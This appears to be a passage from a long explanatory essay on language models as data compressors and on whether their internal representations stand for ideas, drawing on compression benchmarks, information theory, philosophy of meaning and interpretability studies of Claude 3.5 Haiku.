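Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, despite being trained mainly on text. It also had to work on separate pieces of 2,048 bytes, while the conventional programs in the table could use the whole file. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and speech. Delétang and colleagues attribute the difference to the large models' ability to pick up the statistics of new data from the context. The text result is harder to interpret because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so the model may have memorised some of the test text.

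Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, reduced this problem by using text that was new at the time. They collected about 100 million characters each of web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, and measured how well 31 public models compressed them. They measured compression in bits per character because the models split text into different tokens. They compared the results with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

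Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, with a correlation of −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each of the three areas. The relationship was much weaker when the text didn't match the task, as when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of general web pages. They also left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models seemed to have been trained on some of the benchmark questions.

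Huang and colleagues calculated the code lengths from the models' losses, so their result is also a correlation between loss and benchmark scores. It doesn't show that better compression causes higher scores, since larger models with more training data tend to do better on both. A follow-up, *Information Capacity* (2025), therefore measures compression relative to the computation a model requires, and finds that models of different sizes in the same series get similar ratings.

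Recent systems compress text well with much smaller models. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) combines a language model of 135 million weights with several simple predictors that learn from the file as they process it. It compressed 100 megabytes of Wikipedia to 11.7% of their original size, better than the other compressors in the study, although these are one developer's own measurements. Yan and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and their best settings produced files 2.4 to 2.7 times smaller than those from xz, a strong conventional compressor.

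Speed is still a serious weakness. An earlier public program that Yan and colleagues tested restored Wikipedia text at 14.3 kilobytes per second, so a gigabyte would take about 19 hours. They made decoding two to three times faster without changing the compression rate, mainly by moving work to the graphics processor. But the decoder still has to run the model once for every token, because each prediction depends on the tokens before it.

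Predicting several tokens at once would be faster, but it makes the compressed file larger. Suppose a sentence continues with "New York" or "Los Angeles", each half the time. If the model predicts one token at a time, the first word needs 1 bit and the second needs none, since "New" already implies "York". If it has to predict both words separately from the same context, each needs 1 bit. Yan and colleagues show that the extra bits equal the information that the earlier tokens in each group carry about the later ones, which training cannot recover. With groups of six tokens, their files were two to three times larger.

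Adapting a model to a particular kind of text lowers the KL divergence and so shortens the code. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, did this for chatbot conversations. They divided the conversations by topic and trained a small set of additional weights for each of ten topics. The average compressed size fell from 18% to 9%, compared with 77% for gzip. These percentages are relative to the tokenised text, so they aren't comparable with the Wikipedia results.

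Rinberg and colleagues also tried lossy compression, which preserves a text's usefulness but not its wording. When they asked a model to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, the rewritten solutions compressed to about half as many bits as the originals did. They took more bits per character, because the rewriting had removed predictable phrases such as "Therefore", but they had only about a quarter as many characters.

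### Does the size of the model count?

Decompressing these files requires the model. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the model and the compressed text together are 140 times the size of the gigabyte of Wikipedia they replace. Even *Nacrith*'s weights, at about 500 megabytes, are five times the size of the text it compressed.

A two-part code adds the size of the model to the size of the data compressed with it. The more text the model compresses, the less its own size matters. Chinchilla saves 14.7 percentage points compared with LZMA2, so its total, including the model, would be smaller than LZMA2's after about 950 gigabytes of similar text. For a training corpus, the weights can be a negligible part of the total. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, while 15 trillion tokens of four bytes each take up 60,000 gigabytes.

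An online code, also called a prequential code, avoids sending the weights. The encoder and decoder start with identical untrained networks and the same training program. The encoder compresses the first piece of text with its network, then trains the network on that piece. The decoder restores the piece and trains its own network exactly the same way, so both networks are still identical when they reach the next piece. The total code length is the size of the training program plus the sum of the losses on each piece before the network has trained on it. When training makes a single pass through the data, developers already record these losses.

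Suppose a network with 100 million weights trains once on a billion tokens, and its loss averages 4.5 bits per token during training and 4 bits at the end. The online code takes about 4.5 billion bits. A two-part code takes 5.6 billion, with 4 billion for the text and 1.6 billion for the weights at 16 bits each. Delétang and colleagues cite work by Blier and Ollivier showing that the online code is typically shorter for networks with very many weights. But the online code takes a lot of computation, because both the sender and the receiver have to train the network.

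The Hutter Prize, a competition to compress a fixed gigabyte of Wikipedia, scores entries by the size of a self-extracting archive, so any model has to fit inside it (Bowery, 2024). Winners since 2006 have still worked by predicting what comes next. *fx2-cmix*, which won in October 2024, adjusts its predictors as it reads the file, much like an online code, and its developers also shortened the program. A later entry, *cmix-obias*, includes a pretrained network with only 23,002 bytes of weights.

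To measure how well a model predicts new text, as Huang and colleagues did, we don't need to count its weights as part of the compressed size. But ignoring the weights can be badly misleading when we want to know how much structure the model has found in a particular text. A model that had memorised the text word for word would compress it to almost nothing, because the text would already be in the weights.

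### From a compressor back to a predictor

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. To turn a compressor into a predictor, Delétang and colleagues gave each possible next token a weight of 2^(−k), where k is the number of bits it adds to the compressed file. They completed images with gzip this way, and the results were much noisier than Chinchilla's.

Mazor and colleagues point out that this method can introduce a new error at every token. Suppose each token is 0 with probability 60% and 1 with probability 40%. Compressed files contain whole numbers of bits, so the weights are powers of two and can't match these probabilities. If the method gave both tokens 50%, for example, it would lose about 0.029 bits per token, or 29 bits over 1,000 tokens.

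Their own construction avoids this, but only for monotone compressors, which give alphabetically earlier texts earlier codes. Arithmetic coding is monotone because it arranges the intervals in alphabetical order. In the table for "She drank tea", every text beginning "She ate" has an earlier code than every text beginning "She drank".

Call a predictor δ-optimal if its expected loss on a whole text is within δ bits of the lowest possible, and a compressor δ-optimal if its expected code length is within δ bits of the entropy. Mazor and colleagues prove that:

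- from any efficient δ-optimal predictor, we can build an efficient monotone compressor that is (δ + 2)-optimal;
- from any efficient δ-optimal monotone compressor, we can build an efficient predictor that is δ-optimal.

The first result comes from arithmetic coding, which accounts for the 2 bits. To get the second, we can feed random bits to the decompressor and read the text that comes out. If a text has a 5-bit code, the random bits begin with that code 1 time in 32, so the text comes out at least that often. In general, a text with an L-bit code comes out with probability at least 2^(−L), so a predictor that uses these probabilities has a loss of at most L bits on that text.

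The predictor also needs the probability of each next token, which depends on all the texts that could follow. If the compressor is monotone, the random strings that produce texts beginning "She drank" form one unbroken block. A binary search can find each end of the block, and its size gives the probability of "She drank". Dividing that size by the size of the block for "She" gives the probability of "drank" after "She". There are 2^1000 possible random strings of 1,000 bits, but each search takes only about 1,000 steps.

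Without monotonicity, the strings for "She drank" could be scattered anywhere, and this search would fail. Mazor and colleagues show that no other efficient method would always work either, if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

The proof uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from random bits. Suppose each text consists of 2,000 pseudorandom bits followed by the 1,000-bit seed that produced them. A compressor can store only the seed, because the decompressor can use it to regenerate the rest. This takes 1,000 bits, which is the entropy of the texts, so the compression is perfect. An efficient next-token predictor, however, must predict the pseudorandom bits before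 it sees the seed, so it loses about 1 bit on each, or 2,000 bits in total. In general, for any ε above zero, every efficient predictor loses at least (1 − ε)n bits more than the compressor if the seed's length, n bits, is large enough.

If the seed came first, a predictor could run the generator on it and predict everything that follows. Order mattered in the same way in the factorisation example, where "43 × 47 = 2,021" was easier to predict than "2,021 = 43 × 47". A compressor can read the whole text before it writes anything, but a language model has to predict the tokens in order.

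Mazor and colleagues also prove a converse. If even a slightly weaker kind of one-way function doesn't exist, any efficient compressor, monotone or not, can be turned into an efficient predictor that is almost as good. Compression and prediction would then be nearly equivalent.

The slogan that language modelling is compression is therefore accurate in one direction. Any good predictor can be turned into a good compressor, but some good compressors may exploit patterns that no efficient next-token predictor can use. The theorem doesn't establish how common such patterns are in ordinary text, where pseudorandom strings followed by their seeds must be very rare. It also isn't needed to explain why gzip generates poor images, though Mazor and colleagues suggest that the lack of monotonicity contributes to such results. Since gzip compresses images much less than Chinchilla does, we would expect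 it to predict them less well anyway.

### Three things called compression

People also use "compression" for what happens inside a language model, which the equivalence theorem doesn't cover. The table separates three meanings.

| What is compressed | Where the result is stored | Can we recover the original exactly? | Does the training loss reward it directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text, with the model's help | A file | Yes, from the file and the model | Yes |
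| The training corpus | The weights | Only some passages | No |
| The context so far | A hidden state | Often not from that state alone | No |

The loss equals the code length, apart from a small overhead, so reducing the loss directly improves lossless compression. Because lossless compression discards nothing, the file has to include the bits that identify an unlikely word, however unimportant the word is.

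Storage in the weights loses a great deal, since 16 gigabytes can't hold 60,000 gigabytes of varied text. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, describe what a model of limited size should keep. They use a quantity called the Kolmogorov structure function:

h(α) = the smallest −log P_M(X) of any model M that α bits can describe

where X is the corpus and P_M(X) is the probability that M gives it. As α grows, the best model can afford to store rarer patterns. Suppose that storing a fact takes 50 bits and saves 10 bits each time the fact appears. Storing it shortens the total code only if the fact appears more than five times. Grammar appears in every sentence, so it is worth storing first, followed by common facts and then rarer ones.

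Pan and colleagues tested this by training models of different sizes on facts about individuals, some of whom appeared much more often than others. Small models learned only the most frequent facts, and larger models learned progressively rarer ones. Each model failed to learn facts below a certain frequency, which depended on the model's size, even after seeing them many times. This supports Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that limited capacity causes some hallucinations, in addition to those about facts that appear only once in the training data.

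The cross-entropy loss used in ordinary training doesn't include the number of bits needed to describe the model's weights. Training rewards a model for storing information about the corpus only where this improves its predictions. Developers fix the number of weights in advance, and this limited capacity forces the model to leave some information out.

Hidden states can discard information too. If "She drank tea" and "She sipped tea" have the same continuations with the same probabilities, a model can give them the same hidden state without raising its loss. But the loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to tokens, so it doesn't require the two states to be the same. The limited size of a hidden state may lead a model to drop details, but the image experiment described earlier showed that hidden states can keep details the model doesn't need for its answer.

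## Do the representations stand for ideas, or only compress text?

Researchers disagree about whether hidden states represent ideas or only compress text. A model trained on text about dogs, for example, may have an idea of a dog or only a compact record of which words appear near "dog". The answer depends partly on what happens inside the network and partly on how we define an idea.

### What representing an idea could require

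Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several conditions that a state inside a network should meet before we say it represents something. The table applies them to the idea of smallness.

| Requirement | What it means for "small" | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | The hidden state reveals that the text is about something small | Train a probe |
| Use | The model relies on this information when it chooses words | Change the state and see whether the output changes |
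| Generality | "Small", "tiny", the French "petit" and perhaps a picture of a mouse lead to the same state | Compare states across wordings, languages and media |
| Error | The state can be wrong, for example by marking an elephant as small | Look for mistakes, after deciding what the state should track |
| Reference | The state is about small things, and not only about the word "small" | No test that everyone accepts |

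A network can meet the first two requirements without being large or modern. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Li and colleagues recount in their discussion of world models that the network wrote negative reviews when the researchers fixed the neuron's value at zero, and positive ones when they fixed it at one. Li and colleagues consider such a state more interesting if no equally simple method could extract the same information from the output. The neuron is a good example because the probabilities for one next character contain little information about a reviewer's mood.

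The philosopher Harding (2023) holds that a state counts as a representation only if the system uses it for the task it is performing. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about it less general. If a state helps a model both translate a sentence and answer questions about it, we would like to say that the state represents the same thing in both tasks.

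The possibility of error is one difference between having an idea and merely carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. Beliefs can be false, so they must involve something else, or we need a looser notion of information. Harding holds that a representation must be able to be wrong, because misrepresentation should explain a system's failures just as representation explains its successes. *Representation in large language models* drops this requirement, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains behaviour by itself.

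For a language model, it isn't even clear what would count as an error. In the earlier example, a careless author is likely to write that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If the model's internal state favours "Sydney" there, it is right about the text but wrong about Australia. We can find out by experiment which words the state favours, but to call it mistaken, we also have to decide whether it is supposed to track the text or the world.

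### The argument that form isn't meaning

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) traces the debate about meaning in language models back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Harnad compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more words the learner doesn't know. He concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from the senses.

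Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate with them. Their reason is that text contains the words but not the intentions.

They illustrate this with two English speakers who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk well, but then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to defend herself with sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller argue that it couldn't give useful advice.

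As a prediction about language models, the octopus story hasn't held up well. Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears because their training text includes a great deal about bears and sticks, not just two people's messages. But the main argument doesn't depend on the octopus failing. If meaning requires an intention, even perfect advice from the octopus would be only well-chosen words, and the islander would supply the meaning. Bender and other colleagues developed this point in 2021 in the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". Readers are used to text written by people, so they interpret fluent text as if someone meant it.

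A theorem by Merrill and colleagues, which Xie and Alanwar also describe, partly supports both sides. Suppose a learner sees only text, including assertions, such as "3 + 4 = 7", that two expressions have the same value. If each expression keeps the same value wherever it appears, these assertions can be enough for the learner to reproduce the relations of meaning between expressions. If an expression's value can change with context, as the value of "x" does in computer programs, doing so can be impossible for any algorithm.

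Many expressions in natural language, such as "here", "she" and "bank", depend on context as "x" does. However, an impossibility result of this kind concerns the worst case, and a learner might still do well on most ordinary sentences. The positive result is also limited, because a learner could know that "3 + 4" and "7" have the same value without knowing what numbers are.

### The blurry JPEG

In 2013, workers at a German construction company noticed that a photocopier had altered a floor plan. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. To save space, the machine had stored one image for several parts of the page that looked alike. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, Chiang (2023) argues that language models work in a similar way.

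Chiang asks us to imagine compressing the text of the web to one per cent of its size. A program could do this only by discarding the exact wording and keeping statistical regularities. To answer a question, it would fill the gaps by interpolation, as an image program fills in a missing pixel by averaging its neighbours. Its answers would be fluent, so its mistakes would be hard to notice, like the wrong numbers on the copied floor plan. On this account, we should expect hallucinations from a program that reconstructs text after discarding most of it.

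The analogy also offers an explanation for why models seem to understand. A model may reword text only because it couldn't store the original, but we take the rewording as a sign of understanding because a student who explains something in her own words has usually understood it. If the model quoted web pages word for word, we would regard it as a search engine.

Chiang also presents the best argument for the other side. The best way to compress a file with a million examples of arithmetic would probably be to work out the rules and write a calculator program, which could then solve problems that aren't in the file. In this case, extreme compression would require something like understanding. Chiang then points out that GPT-3 hadn't achieved this understanding of arithmetic. It could almost always add or subtract two-digit numbers, but its accuracy fell to 10% with five-digit numbers. Few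 web pages contain "245 + 821", so it wasn't just repeating memorized answers, but its errors suggested that it didn't carry the 1.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how a later model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024), adds numbers. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to take part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a replacement for part of the network, made of 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can recognise. The researchers traced how active features affected one another and the output, then tested the results by changing the same features in the original model.

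To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths at once. One path estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. The other uses a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the answer.

This method differs from the one schools teach, and it is not a blurred copy of sums from the web. The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in text that contains no plus sign. In one example, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year is 1995, because volume 36 appeared 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. An image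 program that averages neighbouring pixels has no part that it can reuse in this way.

Chiang also says the analogy will no longer apply once models write text as good as the text they learned from. Saving a JPEG repeatedly makes it worse, so if the analogy is right, training new models on the output of old ones should produce worse models. Developers now often train models on text that other models wrote. This is some evidence against the analogy, but less than it seems, because developers usually select the best responses or check the answers first, which adds information the first model didn't have.

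More importantly, calling a representation compressed doesn't specify what it contains. A JPEG stores the strengths of simple patterns of light and dark in small blocks of an image. None of these numbers corresponds to a dog, even in a picture of one. The calculator program is also a form of compression, but it has parts that do addition. We have to look inside a language model to find out which of the two it resembles more.

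### How prediction could produce concepts

Ilya Sutskever, whose remark about prediction and reality appeared earlier, gave a more detailed argument in a 2023 talk. Take two collections of data, X and Y, and a very good compressor C. If X and Y have anything in common, compressing them together should take fewer bits than compressing them separately:

|C(XY)| < |C(X)| + |C(Y)|

The vertical bars stand for the length of the compressed file. The compressor can save these bits only by finding what X and Y share. A model trained to predict many kinds of text is under similar pressure to find what those texts share, which is sometimes a fact about the world that they all describe.

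Suppose, for example, that a corpus states the same million facts in English, French and Chinese, and that each fact takes 50 bits to store. A model that kept the languages separate would need 150 million bits. A model that stored each fact once, in a language-neutral form, would need 50 million bits, plus 3 million for three dictionaries of 50,000 concepts at 20 bits per entry. The shared form would save nearly two-thirds of the space, and it would have a separate element for each concept.

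If this is right, the representations can both stand for ideas and compress text, because concepts would be the parts that a good compressor reuses. As with belief states, though, gradient descent may not find the most efficient solution, and training does not favor learning a concept that never improves the model's predictions.

Many critics think such arguments can't succeed, because they believe a system that learns only from strings of words can only learn about strings. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, call this mistake the "String Statistics Strawman". It goes back to Noam Chomsky's 1957 sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical even though its words hardly ever occur together. Simple models based on word counts couldn't tell it apart from an ungrammatical string. The mistake is to assume that current models have the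 same limitation because they are also statistical and learn from strings.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that what a system learns from doesn't limit what it can represent. Children learn language largely from sounds, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. Some well-known probabilistic models build sentences out of nested phrases, so a system can output probabilities and still represent grammatical structure.

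Experiments can test whether a particular network learns abstract rules. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a rule based on word order instead of phrase structure. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used the same training data with a different objective, and their models learned the rule based on phrase structure. The training objective can therefore determine whether a model learns an abstract rule, even when the text stays the same.

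This reply refutes the claim that learning from text makes abstract representations impossible. It doesn't answer Bender and Koller's argument, because grammatical structure is a property of form. Futrell and Mahowald agree with some critics that models lack the communicative goals behind human language, and they expect interactive training to help.

### The same features in three languages

If models store ideas independently of language, the same features should be active when the same text appears in different languages. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features that seemed to be multilingual, and 20 of them were active in all three languages. Some stood for smallness, some for the idea of an opposite, and some for the answer, largeness. Other features tracked the language and selected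 the right word for "large".

The researchers then changed each part of the calculation separately:

- They replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym". The model then gave a word for "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat. The model then gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- They replaced the features that detect the language. The model then gave the same answer in a different language.

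In the first two experiments, the replacement features came from an English prompt but worked just as well in French and Chinese. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the experiments also test whether the model uses the features. They show that the model can combine an operation with an idea and a language, and that each part still works when the others change.

A broader test used paragraphs on many topics and their translations. For each pair of languages, Lindsey and colleagues divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If 300 features are active for the English version, 250 for the French and 150 for both, the result is 150/400, or 37.5%. They compared these results with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle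 were shared much more. This makes sense, since the model's input and output are words in a particular language, but much of the computation in between doesn't have to depend on those words.

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different alphabets. If models share features to save space, the smaller model should share more, because it has less room and so more need to store each fact only once. Sharing features may also speed up learning, because a fact the model reads in French then improves its predictions in Chinese. Or a larger model may be better at finding the connections between languages. Comparing two models isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

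English still seems to be the default output, since the shared features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on the French or Chinese one. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that models trained on different mixtures of languages developed shared representations even when no language dominated the mixture. This suggests that the shared features are not just English ones that the model translates everything into. The paper attributes the sharing to the architecture, but the text itself could also be responsible, since people write about much the same world in every language.

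The experiment on language mixtures is also more direct evidence about next-token prediction, because it varied the pretraining text. Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, which could have strengthened or altered some of its features.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish the successes. The replacement features only approximate the original model, and they don't cover its attention mechanism, which carries part of the effect of the "opposite" features. Only 10 of the 27 multilingual features were important enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three languages. To turn opposites into synonyms, the researchers had to set the new features to about six times their normal strength, which may put the network into a state it would never reach on its own.

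Other experiments in the same study suggest that not all these features are early guesses about the next word. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Texas were active, although "Texas" wasn't the answer. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model also chose rhymes in advance. At the end of one line of a poem, it already had features for a word that could end the next line, such as "rabbit". In 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for a different word at this point, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time.

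### Representations that a model can put into words

People can talk about some of what happens in their brains but not most of it. You can describe your plan to buy groceries, but not how your brain keeps you upright as you plan. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) proposes that language models have a similar division. It describes a set of representations, called the J-space, that occupies a band of middle layers and whose contents the model can report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations with thoughts that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning.

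The idea comes from global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. Two of the theory's founders, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), respond to the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Press headlines also raised the question of consciousness, according to *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website. We can leave that question aside here. People have many ideas that they aren't conscious of at a given moment, so a state could represent an idea without being conscious.

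A model's ability to report its representations is relevant to the requirement of use. A probe may find information that the model doesn't use, but if the model can describe a state's content, at least some of its mechanisms have access to that content. The case that the state stands for an idea is stronger if the model can also reason with the content, because an idea should be available for many purposes.

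A model's reports about itself can be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added 6 and 9 and carried the 1, as schools teach, but its features showed that it had used a different method. It had probably learned the explanation from texts in which people explain their sums. A report therefore needs an independent check, such as changing the internal state it describes and seeing whether the report and the rest of the model's behaviour change together. The addition features also suggest that a model can have a general and useful state that it cannot report.

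Anthropic carried out the study on its own model, Claude. Its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses it invited from outside experts. Dehaene and Naccache discussed the work with one of its researchers while the report was still being revised, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore well informed, but it isn't a replication. Claude has also had extensive post-training, including training on conversations, so its ability to report on its own states may not come from predicting text.

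### Broad categories and fine distinctions

We can also ask whether a model's representations resemble human concepts. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people don't treat all members of a category alike. Most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they can rate these differences fairly consistently.

Shani and colleagues (2025) compared language models with data from classic experiments of this kind. They grouped words by the similarity of the models' vectors and checked whether the groups matched the categories people use. They also checked whether the words people consider typical of a category were closest to its name. The models reproduced the broad categories well above chance but captured differences in typicality much less well. Xie and Alanwar summarise the result by saying that language models compress harder than people do.

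The comparison relies on a score that adds two costs:

score = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits needed to identify an item's group. Distortion measures how much the items within a group differ, and β sets how much distortion counts toward the score. Sorting eight equally common animals into two groups of four takes 1 bit per animal. Sorting them into four groups of two takes 2 bits, but there is less distortion because the animals in each group are more alike. A low score means an efficient compromise between complexity and distortion. By this measure, the models' groups were more efficient than human categories.

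A lower score doesn't mean that the models have better concepts. Human concepts may look inefficient because the score doesn't measure most of what people use them for. People use categories to store information, but also to decide what to eat and what to run away from. Knowing that penguins can't fly takes a few extra bits to store, but it helps someone who is trying to catch one.

The method could also exaggerate the difference. If the distances between items come from a model's own vectors, groups formed from those vectors have a built-in advantage over groups that people formed for other reasons. The tests also present words by themselves, and a model may represent a penguin's peculiarities only when a sentence makes them relevant, as in "The penguin tried to fly, but". The study is therefore better evidence about how models arrange isolated words than about what they can distinguish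 in context.

People also don't share a single concept for each word against which a model's could be compared. Xie and Alanwar cite a study in which people's judgments about common nouns fell into distinct groups. For words such as "penguin", a sample of 100 people had between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings, yet people assumed that others shared their own. A model could therefore differ from the average person and still be close to some actual people. However, Xie and Alanwar report that no model has matched the variety of concepts in a human population, and that training models to behave as their developers want makes the models' concepts even less varied.

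### Do a model's words refer to things?

Suppose a model has a state for "elm" that meets every requirement so far. It is easy to decode, affects the model's answers, and works in several languages. We can still ask whether the state is about elms.

Many philosophers think a word's reference doesn't depend only on what is in the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam pointed out that someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to talk about elms, because other speakers know the difference. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to a person because someone once gave it to that person and a chain of speakers has passed it on, so you can refer to Aristotle even if most of what you believe about him is false.

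Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply these ideas to language models. A model learns from text in which people used words to refer to things. If someone who knows little about elms can still refer to them by picking up the word from others, perhaps a model can too. The main difficulty is that, on Kripke's account, a speaker has to intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they learned it from, and it isn't clear that a model has any such intention.

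Xie and Alanwar review other arguments, which rely on the model's internal structure. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts, and that a model trained on text can learn many of these relations. Anders Søgaard argues that a model can probably learn what words refer to from text alone, because patterns in how words occur together are similar across languages and media. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a model can refer to things without a body. Ellie Pavlick thinks it is too early to dismiss models for lacking symbols or grounding, because we know so little about their representations.

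A thought experiment in the style of Putnam's shows how two models with the same internal structure could differ in what their words refer to. In it, a planet is the mirror image of ours, and its people call "left" what we would call right but write exactly the same books as we do. A model trained on their books in the same way as ours would have the same weights, and so the same relations among its internal states. But if their word "left" refers to a different direction from ours, and each model's word refers to whatever its community's word does, then "left" refers to different directions in the two models. No probe or intervention could detect this difference, because the two networks are identical.

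Experiments on a network can therefore settle whether information can be decoded from a representation, whether the network uses it, and how general the representation is, but reference depends on these facts only under some theories of meaning. The table compares four theories.

| What gives a word its meaning | Could a model trained only on text have it? |
|---|---|
| Its relations to other concepts | Yes, as far as the model's states have the same relations |
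| A chain of use that goes back to the thing | Yes, if the model counts as part of the chain |
| What a speaker intends to communicate | Only if the model has intentions |
| Experience of the thing | No |

The cross-language experiments show that some of the relations are in place, so they should be very important to anyone who accepts the theory in the first row. Someone who holds the theory in the last row can accept all the results and still deny that the model means anything.

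Xie and Alanwar suggest a compromise. They compare language to a community's shared codebook, in which each word is an index to content in people's heads. A model can learn from text how the entries relate to one another, but it infers each entry's content from neighbouring entries rather than perceiving it. They compare this to what people born blind know about animals' appearance. That knowledge, learned through language, agrees with sighted people's on most points and differs most on colour. If we say that blind people have ideas of animals they have never seen, we can't deny ideas to a model just because it has never seen one either. But blind people have touched and heard many other things, so the comparison doesn't show that a system could have ideas with no senses at all.

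Many current models take in images as well as text, but this may not solve the problem. Xie and Alanwar tested whether six such models use the images by giving them images and text that disagreed. An ideal observer relies more on whichever source is more reliable. The models changed their answers in the right direction, but only 11 to 82% as much as an ideal observer would, and many of their answers copied the text.

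Robots provide an even clearer test, because they have to act on what words refer to. Xie and Alanwar trained a robot's control model in a scene where only the spoken or written instruction identified the task, and it carried out the right task in 97% of trials. In scenes where the arrangement of objects also identified the task, the same kind of model followed the instruction in 0% of trials. A single model trained on both kinds of scene scored 98% and 0%. The model could clearly learn to connect words with actions, but training did not require it to when the arrangement of objects was enough to predict the right action.
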